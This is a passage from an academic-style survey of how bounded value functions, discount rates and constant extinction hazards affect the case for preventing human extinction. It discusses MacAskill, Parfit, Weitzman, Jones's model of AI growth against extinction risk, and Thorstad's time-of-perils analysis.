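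The other possibility is that the difference humanity makes to the universe has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On such a view, only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. The limit must also be low enough for humanity to approach it. Otherwise, the view is almost linear.

MacAskill's main objection is that such a ceiling can lead us to choose the option with worse prospects for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and humanity has two options.

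| | If the rest is worth 10 | If the rest is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if humanity does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Total under option A | 20 | 10 |
| Total under option B | 11 | 21 |

Option A leads to a total of 10 or 20, and option B to 11 or 21, with equal chances in each case. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B makes a difference of either 1 or 21. If we apply f to the difference, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.70.

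*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) raises related objections to this desire in individuals. It describes Jon, who hears of a landslide and can help with the rescue. If the disaster is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will still die. Jon hopes the disaster is severe so that he can save more people. Greaves and colleagues think this hope reflects a wish for moral glory more than concern for the victims. But the severity is outside his control, so the hope need not lead him to act badly.

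They find it more serious when people are averse to risk in the difference they make, because this aversion affects their choices and can produce worse results when many people act on it. The same could happen with civilizations. Suppose each of 1,000 civilizations can either add 2 units of good for certain or take an independent 50% chance of adding 10. If each applies f to its own contribution, the certain gain scores 0.63 and the gamble 0.50, so all choose the certain gain and together add 2,000 units. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have added about 5,000.

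The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests several repairs. One is to sort each option's possible outcomes before comparing the options, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which state of the rest of the universe. Sorted from worst to best, the totals under option B are 11 higher than if humanity does nothing, and those under option A are 10 higher, so B ranks above A. As the post acknowledges, most of its proposals have the drawback that the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

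### Netting goods against bads

Most futures would contain both goods and bads, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining them. We could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the bounded function f to the result, or apply f to each separately and add the two values. If bads mirror goods, x units of bad are worth −f(x).

| Future | Netted first | Bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods and 1 bad | f(9) = 0.99 | f(10) − f(1) = 0.60 |
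| 5 goods and no bads | f(5) = 0.92 | f(5) = 0.92 |

The first future is better if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound, and the second is better if we bound the good and the bad separately. With separate bounds, the tenth unit of good adds less than 0.01 because the curve is almost flat by then, but the first unit of bad subtracts 0.39 because the curve is steepest near zero.

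Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to bound goods and bads separately, but this makes the view extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose a civilization fills all 10²² stars, and one of them is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.63, so the whole future is worth 0.37. That is less than the 0.63 for common-sense utopia around a single star, although only one part in 10²² of the civilization is bad. The same share of the world's wealth today, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

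Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, and its value depends heavily on which rule we use. We assume that the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, and that the ceiling is low enough for 10²⁵ happy beings almost to reach it. If we bound happiness and suffering separately, the suffering almost reaches the floor and roughly cancels out the happiness, so the future is worth about the same as extinction. If we subtract the suffering from the happiness before applying the bound, the future is worth almost as much as any future could be.

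But netting creates a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, so the net value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the net total to 2 units and the value of the whole future to 0.63. It seems strange that such a small addition could take a future from no better than extinction to more than halfway to the upper limit.

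Variable-value theories avoid this jump, because one more happy star system hardly changes the average welfare across two million galaxies. However, Tarsney and Thomas showed that if we apply such a theory to the universe as a whole, a large enough background population makes it almost additive. For its upper limit to matter to humanity's choices, we would have to apply it only to humanity's part, which brings back the objections to valuing the difference we make.

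### Whether disvalue has a floor

The function f treats bads as the mirror image of goods, so it has a floor. This means that adding misery to an already terrible world barely lowers its value. A world with 20 units of bad and no good has a value of −0.99995. If we bound good and bad separately, adding 10³⁰ units of bad and one unit of good raises that value to about −0.61, because the one unit of good adds 0.39 while the extra misery subtracts only 0.00005.

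Netting first would rule out that trade but permit a similar gamble. Suppose a coin toss will add either 10³⁰ more units of bad or 20 units of good to the same world. The first outcome is worth −1 and the second 0, so the gamble has an expected value of −0.5. On this view, taking the gamble is better than leaving the world as it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard such results as reason to reject any floor that makes a practical difference, whichever way we combine goods and bads.

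Beckstead and Thomas are also especially sceptical of floors, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. They describe a negative version of timidity, on which we sometimes shouldn't accept a slightly higher chance of a bad outcome in return for making it far less bad. This amounts to extreme risk-seeking when outcomes are very bad, which they find even less plausible than the caution that a ceiling produces when outcomes are very good.

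If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, a terrible future can be far worse than any good future is good. Suppose the value of goods still follows f, but x units of bad are worth −x/2, so each additional unit of bad matters as much as the last. In a good future, each of the 10²² stars has 2 units of good, as much as common-sense utopia, and in a terrible future, each has 2 units of bad. Since neither future mixes goods with bads, it makes no difference whether we subtract bads from goods before valuing them.

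| View | Value of the good future | Value of the terrible future | Chance of a terrible future at which survival is no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10²² | −10²² | 1 in 2 |
| Ceiling and floor, with bads mirroring goods | 1 | −1 | 1 in 2 |
| Ceiling, with a floor at −10,000 | 1 | −10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Ceiling and no floor | 1 | −10²² | About 1 in 10²² |

In the last row, s is 10²², although the two futures are equal in size and intensity. If q is 1%, extinction is better once the terrible future would spread to more than 99 stars, however large and happy the good future would be. Parfit rejected this combination of limited goods and unlimited bads as absurd. A very low floor would reduce s, but in the example with a floor at −10,000, extinction is still better when q is 1%. Such a floor also permits limitless additional misery once a world is close enough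 to it.

If we also bound goods and bads separately, extinction can be better even when a good future is certain. One star containing 2 units of misery has a value of −1, which cancels everything the other stars can contribute. Any further misery makes the future worse than extinction. This resembles the lexical views in the previous section, because once suffering passes a certain amount, no amount of happiness can compensate for it.

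Moorhouse and MacAskill looked for a plausible view on which common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be. The best candidate they found has a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes and nets goods against bads. They find it strange that this view is also unusually likely to favour extinction if it has no floor or a very low one. MacAskill adds that even a view with a ceiling and no floor could favour human survival, because if humanity died out, aliens might settle our part of the universe, and their civilization might be even more likely than ours to produce a terrible future.

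## Discount rates and economic models of catastrophe

Like a ceiling on value, discounting makes a vast future matter less, but because of when it happens rather than how much it contains. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today. Economists discount for two separate reasons, only one of which could make the happiness or suffering of later people less important.

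### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which they name after the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the social discount rate, the lowest riskless return that would justify giving up some consumption now for more consumption later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 2, an extra dollar adds a quarter as much welfare for someone who consumes twice as much. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare itself loses weight only because it comes later.

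Suppose δ is 0, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, so that r is 4%. In a century, people will be about 7.4 times as rich, and an extra dollar will add only 1/55 as much to their welfare. A project that pays them a million dollars then is therefore worth about $18,000 today. Because δ is 0, the calculation still gives a year of happy life a century from now the same weight as one today.

If people were going to get poorer, the same reasoning would make future consumption more valuable than present consumption. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) points out that unmanaged climate change could make people poorer. With δ at 0, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r would be −2%.

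Applying r to the lives that extinction prevents would be a mistake. The term ηg reflects how much a little more consumption would help people who will exist anyway, but extinction prevents people from existing. Of the two terms in r, only δ could reduce the weight given to their welfare.

In their work on climate change, the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern set δ at 1.5% and 0.1% respectively. Stern included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefits arrive. Welfare 100 years from now has a weight of about 0.23 at Nordhaus's rate and 0.90 at Stern's.

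### The dispute over pure time preference

Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero, apart from any allowance for the risk of extinction. Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of his happiness "from a universal point of view", though he allowed that our effects on posterity are more uncertain. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he discounted at a constant rate later in the same paper. Critics of utilitarianism often agree, and Mogensen cites John Rawls and Simon Caney as examples in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*. Caney argues that a person's place in time does not make her more deserving or her needs less pressing.

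Some economists reply that the discount rate should reflect the choices people actually make. People borrow at interest to consume sooner, and they expect a return for waiting. Nordhaus therefore chose values of δ and η that fit the returns on real investments. But these returns determine only r, not δ and η separately. With growth at 2%, a return of 5.5% fits both a δ of 1.5% with an η of 2 and a δ of 0.1% with an η of 2.7.

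People's impatience about their own lives is also a poor guide to how they should treat others. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) allows that if welfare consists in satisfying preferences, a person's wish to have good things sooner counts like any other preference. Across generations, however, some people gain the earlier benefit and others lose the later one, so no single person's preference covers the exchange. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that market interest rates reflect people's choices in imperfect capital markets, not how a society ought to value later lives.

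Another argument for discounting is that we would otherwise have to make enormous sacrifices. If an investment brings a small benefit to every later generation forever, the benefits eventually outweigh almost any cost today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, a δ of zero would require us to save at least two-thirds of our income, which he found unacceptable. Parfit answered that if there is a limit to what morality can demand of one generation, we should say so and not pretend that later people matter less. A higher η would also reduce the required saving, since it gives less weight to benefits for people who will be richer than we are.

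Arrow thought a result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans was a stronger argument. If generations continue forever, no complete ranking of their infinite streams of welfare can satisfy the usual conditions unless it gives less weight to the far future. Chichilnisky and colleagues escape this result because humanity will certainly end. If it is likely to end soon enough, the expected number of people is finite, and we can add up their expected welfare without giving anyone less weight for being born late.

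### Partiality and nearness in time

Mogensen defends a positive δ on different grounds. People may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers have lower moral status. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, and each later generation is less closely related to us. We may therefore give extra weight to the welfare of our nearest descendants, and less extra weight to each generation after them.

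Parfit raised two objections to basing a standard discount rate on family ties. He held that special relationships make no difference when an act would inflict grave harm, and that we should never count our own descendants for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen rejects the first objection. He argues that it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but that you have a much stronger reason not to if the one is your own child.

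Mogensen accepts Parfit's point about strangers, which means that δ must fall towards zero over time. At a constant 1.5%, compounded annually, welfare in 500 years would have a weight of about 1/1,710. To justify this, we would have to value a benefit to one of us more than the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive now, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

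Family ties would seem to give each person a different set of discount rates, with no discounting at all for the descendants of strangers. Mogensen responds by asking what everyone now alive has reason to do together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two people, but only by acting together. Neither parent has reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Humanity as a whole may likewise have reason to favour the next generation, because its members are all our children.

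A weight of 1/500 does little to reduce the importance of a long future, because a billion years of welfare at that weight would still count as much as two million years at full weight. Mogensen accepts that concern for vast future populations might therefore dominate our decisions. His argument is about what we have reason to do, and it leaves open whether a world is worse if its happiness comes later.

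In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) makes the stronger claim that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, even towards strangers. He imagines a person trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. A discount rate of 0.26% a year is enough to support that choice.

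The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that this concerns how bad the deaths are, whereas his claim is about our duties. Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. But respondents may have doubted that the later lives would be saved, and Frederick warned that the question could lead people to think that future lives should count for less.

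Even Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate, because saving one person today would eventually take priority over saving a billion people later. At 1.5% a year, this happens after about 1,400 years. He thinks the weight given to future people must level off above zero, since we have a general duty to save people, however distant they are.

The drawback of such a declining rate is that our priorities can change merely because time passes. Suppose the weight is 1 for people in danger now, 0.5 for people in danger in 50 years and 0.4 for people in danger in 100 years. Today, saving 15 people in 100 years takes priority over saving ten in 50 years, by a weighted total of 6 to 5. Fifty years from now, saving the ten will take priority, by 10 to 7.5. Lloyd compares this with a man who wants to fund a museum for his wife's archaeological finds, but knows that he will later be widowed and marry a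 cancer researcher. His obligations will change, so he has some reason now to make the museum's funding irrevocable.

Lloyd also reports that, to some people, nearness in time seems to matter even more for the duty not to kill than for the duty to save. This is almost the opposite of Parfit's view about grave harms. Lloyd leaves open whether these people are right, but if they are, it would be easier to justify present benefits that risk inflicting vast suffering on people in the far future.

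### What a constant rate does

At a constant rate δ, welfare t years from now has a weight of e^(−δt). A steady flow of one unit a year is then worth

∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) dt = 1/δ.

At a discount rate of 1%, an endless future with a constant yearly flow of value is worth 100 years of that flow. At 0.1%, it is worth 1,000 years. At 1%, the first 500 years supply 99.3% of the total, so human extinction 500 years from now would remove less than 1% of it.

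Discounting can reverse Parfit's judgement about the two nuclear wars. Suppose a war kills 99% of people and the population then grows back at 2% a year, which takes about 230 years. We assume that average welfare stays the same throughout, and we ignore the suffering of the victims. The table gives the losses in years of total welfare at the pre-war level.

| Discount rate | Loss if 99% die | Further loss if everyone dies |
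|---|---|---|
| 0, over a billion years | 181 | About 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 164 | 836 |
| 1% | 81 | 19 |

At a discount rate of 1%, the deaths of the first 99% of people account for most of the loss from extinction. At 0.1%, Parfit's ranking still holds, but the loss from the last 1% dying is only about five times as large as the loss from the first 99% dying.

If the flow of welfare grows over time, the total is larger. For any whole number k, a flow proportional to tᵏ has a total proportional to k!/δᵏ⁺¹, which is finite. For example, a civilization that spread through space at a steady speed would occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time. If the flow in t years is 1 + (t/100)³ times the present flow, the future is worth 700 years of the present flow at a discount rate of 1%, and about six million years at 0.1%.

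If a flow of value starts at 1 a year and grows exponentially at a rate n, its discounted total is 1/(δ − n), where δ is the discount rate. With δ at 1%, growth of 0.5% doubles the total from 100 to 200, and growth of 0.9% raises it to 1,000. If growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, the total is infinite. Such growth can't go on forever, because a civilization can spread no faster than light and each region can support a limited number of people. At 1% a year, a population would multiply nearly 500 million times in 2,000 years.

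### When the suffering comes

In the illustrative case, discounting leaves s unchanged if the good and the terrible future follow the same pattern over the same period, but lowers it if the suffering comes later. Suppose a good future would begin now, and a terrible one would contain nothing good or bad for T years and then follow the same pattern. The value of s then becomes

s × e^(−δT).

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a delay of 500 years makes the suffering count for about 0.7% as much, so an s of 10 falls to 0.067. Survival is then better than extinction unless the chance of the terrible future exceeds 94%, compared with 9% without the delay.

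The effect is even stronger if the centuries before the suffering are happy. At 1%, 500 years at +1 a year are worth 99.3, and endless misery at −10 a year after that subtracts only 6.7, so this future would be much better than extinction. The misery would have to be about 147 times as intense as the earlier happiness to cancel it. A constant rate of 1% would allow us to accept endless misery for everyone afterwards in exchange for five good centuries. This seems a stronger objection to the rate than anything it implies about extinction. At 0.1%, misery 0.65 times as intense as the happiness is enough to make the future worse than extinction.

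If the suffering came first and the good future started 500 years late, discounting at 1% would raise s from 10 to about 1,480.

### Curved utility

Economic models of catastrophe usually measure how well people's lives go by their consumption. They therefore need a utility function, which turns consumption into welfare. A standard choice is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η),

or ū + log c if η is 1. Here c is a person's consumption, η is the same number as in the Ramsey rule, and the constant ū helps to fix how good it is to be alive.

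If η is 2, the function is ū − 1/c. As consumption rises, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. As consumption falls towards zero, 1/c grows without limit, so utility has no lower bound. Utility has an upper bound but no lower bound for every η above 1. When η is 1, it has neither.

This ceiling applies to one person's utility at one time. Total utility can still grow with the number of people and years, so the ceiling does not limit how much value extinction could destroy.

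### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme disasters

The dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2009, depends on the lack of a floor. He asked how much we should be willing to give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. When η is 2, the value of the extra unit quadruples each time consumption halves. Suppose consumption may fall to 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of its present level, and so on without end, and each possibility is a third as likely as the one before. Each possibility then adds 4/3 as much to the extra unit's expected value as the one before, so the expected value is infinite.

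Weitzman argued that climate change might involve a "fat tail" of this kind, in which the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes fall too slowly. We have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so we can't rule out that the range of outcomes is much wider than it appears. Discounting does not help, because an infinite value multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite. Weitzman could make the value finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, but the answer then depended heavily on that minimum. He concluded that assumptions about extreme disasters may matter more than the choice of discount rate.

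Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly enough and people are so averse to very low consumption that its badness has no limit. But people regularly accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which suggests that they do not treat even death as infinitely bad. Societies can also learn whether the climate is unusually sensitive and, if it is, reduce emissions before consumption collapses.

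Nordhaus's doubt that badness is unlimited matters for extinction too. If each halving of consumption were half as likely as the one before, expected utility itself would be minus infinity when η is 2. Since extinction has value 0, even a tiny chance of facing this range of outcomes would make survival worse than extinction, because some survivors might be extraordinarily poor, whether or not they suffered. It is easier to believe that the formula fails at very low consumption than that extreme poverty is infinitely worse than extinction.

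### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the same kind of utility function to ask how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, artificial intelligence (AI) raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He sets the utility of death at 0 and estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. The expected loss from one more year of use is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, while consumption rises by 10%.

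As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop using the technology when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on η.

| η | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year equals 12% of a year's consumption, and people should not use the technology at all. Poorer people have more to gain. When η is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times her annual consumption, so even a risk of 2% a year would be worth taking at first.

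The results in the table vary so much because η determines whether utility has an upper limit. If current consumption is 1 and η is 2, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c, so people now have a utility of 6 and could never exceed 7, however rich they became. When η is 1, utility is 6 + log c, which has no upper limit.

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk taken when people adopt the technology. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may also halve. The next table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

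| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't have diminishing returns in this model.

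These figures assume a discount rate of 1% after subtracting the birth rate. Jones also tries −0.45%, which gives the future more weight. When η is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction destroys more value. But if mortality halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. Because the birth rate is fixed, lower mortality permanently raises population growth and reduces the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. By the formula for a steady flow, this makes the future eleven times as valuable, so a roughly one-in-eleven chance of getting it is enough. The 91.2% therefore depends on the difference in exponential growth lasting forever. Jones also considers a world without discounting in which the same number of people are born each year. He finds that a risk of up to 50% is worth taking there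 if it doubles lifespans.

A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that Jones overvalues options that risk extinction because he leaves out digital people and the vast region of space humanity might settle. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the two wars has reason to accept less risk than the tables suggest.

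### Lives worse than death

In Jones's second model, the technology either kills everyone or makes life better. Like most economic models of catastrophe, it leaves out futures in which people survive but have lives worse than death. His utility function is negative only when people are poor. When η is 2, this means consumption below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. When η is 3, the threshold is about $11,100. Many people live on less and clearly want to go on living. The formula would also assign high utility to people who suffer terribly in a rich world.

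In Jones's case where consumption becomes infinite, mortality stays the same and η is 2, the acceptable risk of extinction is 7.1%. Suppose success has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and the technology also has a probability p of leading to a terrible future worth −s. Each percentage point of p then does as much harm as 1 + s percentage points of extinction risk, because it both removes a chance of success and adds a chance of misery. If s is 10, a 0.65% chance of the terrible future is enough to make the technology not worth using, even with no risk of extinction. If s is 100, a 0.07% chance is enough.

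## How long and how large the lost future would be

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount later welfare for the chance of extinction, as Stern did at 0.1% a year in the Stern Review, his report on the economics of climate change for the British government. If h is the hazard rate, the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given year if it has survived so far, its chance of surviving t years is

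(1 − h)ᵗ.

Multiplying later welfare by this chance has the same effect as discounting at a constant rate, but it does not treat later people as less important. If we learned that humanity would certainly exist in 500 years, we would stop discounting for the risk of extinction before then, but pure time preference would remain unchanged.

If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, and the chance of lasting a million years is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. The possibility of surviving for the billion years in Parfit's argument therefore adds almost nothing to the expected length of the future.

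The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, according to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*. If we find annual extinction risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, we should average the survival chances, not the rates. Humanity's chance of lasting 5,000 years is 0.7% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower one, an average of 31%. That average corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.024% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Over longer periods, the equivalent constant rate gets even closer to Ng's figure, because humanity will probably survive that long only if the lower rate is correct.

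### When the total is finite

Chichilnisky and colleagues give exact conditions for adding up welfare in this way. They start from an impartial observer who doesn't know which person she will be and has an equal chance of being anyone. Equal chances are impossible with infinitely many possible people, so they instead make her chance of being a given person proportional to the probability that humanity survives until that person's generation.

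Let σₜ be the chance that humanity survives until generation t, and nₜ the number of people in that generation. The method works only if the expected number of people,

σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …,

is finite. Survival chances must therefore fall fast enough to outweigh any growth in population. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a population that grows by 0.05% a year has a finite expected total, about twice that of a constant population. If it grows by 0.2% a year forever, the total is infinite.

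The other condition is that each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit, with non-existence set at zero. Without these limits, average welfare could grow faster than the chance of survival falls, and the total could be infinite even with a constant population. The limits apply to individual lives, not to a whole future.

The first condition would fail if the hazard declined quickly enough. Suppose it is 10% this century and halves every century after that. Humanity would then have an 81% chance of never dying out, and the expected total number of people would be infinite even if the population stayed constant. Chichilnisky and colleagues rule this out because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts will always carry some risk. They count only these unavoidable background hazards, not new dangers that foolish policies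 create.

### A constant risk in every century

A constant hazard also limits how much we can gain by making the present safer. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, analyses a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is h per century forever. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v(1 − h)/h.

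At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fh. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus a future worth V, and together these come to v/h. The gain is therefore

fh × v/h = fv.

The value of a given fractional cut in this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% gains half a century's value, and so does halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but the expected future after it is shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's value. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting the risk by one trillionth is worth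 a hundredth of a life, far less than Bostrom's calculation implied.

If we instead compare cuts of one percentage point, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. Such a cut is worth half a century at a risk of 2% a century, but only a twentieth of a century at 20%. This conflicts with the common view that efforts to prevent extinction matter more if the danger is greater.

The result does not depend on the total view, but it assumes that every century has the same value. Thorstad also considers cases in which a century's value grows in proportion to its number in the sequence, the square of that number or, for a civilization that spreads steadily through space, its cube. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of this century's value.

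| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The gains can be enormous, but mostly when the risk is low. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, because demographers expect the population to shrink and because such growth would require a civilization to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries.

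Reducing the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If each century has the same value and a 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries adds only five-ninths of a century's value, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries.

### If the danger passes

The main way to restore the importance of preventing extinction is to suppose that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then falls to a lower level, h′. The future after the danger is worth v(1 − h′)/h′, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

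fv[1 − (1 − h)ᴺ] + fh(1 − h)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − h′)/h′.

The first term is always less than v, so a large gain must come from the second. That term is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The next table again shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
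|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever we do about the first century.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater unity among nations, for example, might lead a country with 5% of the world's population to consider everyone's interests, which would multiply the number of people it cares about by at most twenty. The risk would have to become 200 times smaller to fall from 20% to 0.1%, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect unity to reduce it that much.

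Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. A hostile artificial intelligence or an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone on Earth might also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would have more warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

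Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, risk rises with the production of consumer goods and falls with the production of safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for several centuries, but under certain conditions it then falls towards zero. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* attributes this result mainly to the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough, but had not checked this by removing population growth from the model.

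One of Thorstad's objections is that the largest risks come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

These are reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but they don't prove that it will stay high. They may also make little difference to the expected value of reducing risk now, because even an unlikely fall can account for most of that value. Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, with a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the fall were impossible. If the risk could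 instead fall to one in a million per century, the same 1% chance would make the cut worth about 160 centuries.

Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, Thorstad's argument does not show that preventing extinction has only modest expected value. But it does show that most of that value comes from futures in which humanity becomes far safer than it is now.

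### Whether people would pay for safety

Aschenbrenner's model requires people to become more willing to invest in safety, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that awareness of extinction risk could make them less willing.

In their model, people face a yearly risk m of dying individually and a risk M that everyone dies. Someone who cares only about herself weights consumption t years from now by

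[(1 − m)(1 − M)]ᵗ,

since it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares about her descendants can think of them as benefiting in her place. If births balance deaths, her own mortality drops out, and the weight becomes (1 − M)ᵗ. Having children therefore protects against individual mortality but not against extinction, which would kill the children too.

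Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a gene. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so replacing each person who dies with one child only partly protects a genetic line, while extinction risk still counts in full.

If the perceived risk of extinction rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight on welfare a century from now falls from about 0.90 to 0.37. All long-term projects then look less attractive, including those that would reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a trap, because a society that becomes more endangered also becomes more short-sighted. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure will work, since people can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

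That exception covers much of what people would realistically propose. In Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is equally valuable at any risk level, so higher risk does not weaken the case for it. The trap is more plausible for measures that cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points or bring benefits only much later. Growiec and Prettner derive people's discount rates from the risk but do not model how much people would choose to spend on prevention.

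Extinction risk may also explain only a small part of people's impatience. Growiec and Prettner report that economists typically use discount rates of around 5% a year in models of the whole economy. If extinction risk accounted for 0.1 percentage points of that and then rose to 1 percentage point, the total would be about 5.9%. That increase could affect some investments, but it would not make patient people impatient.

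### Whether the population would recover

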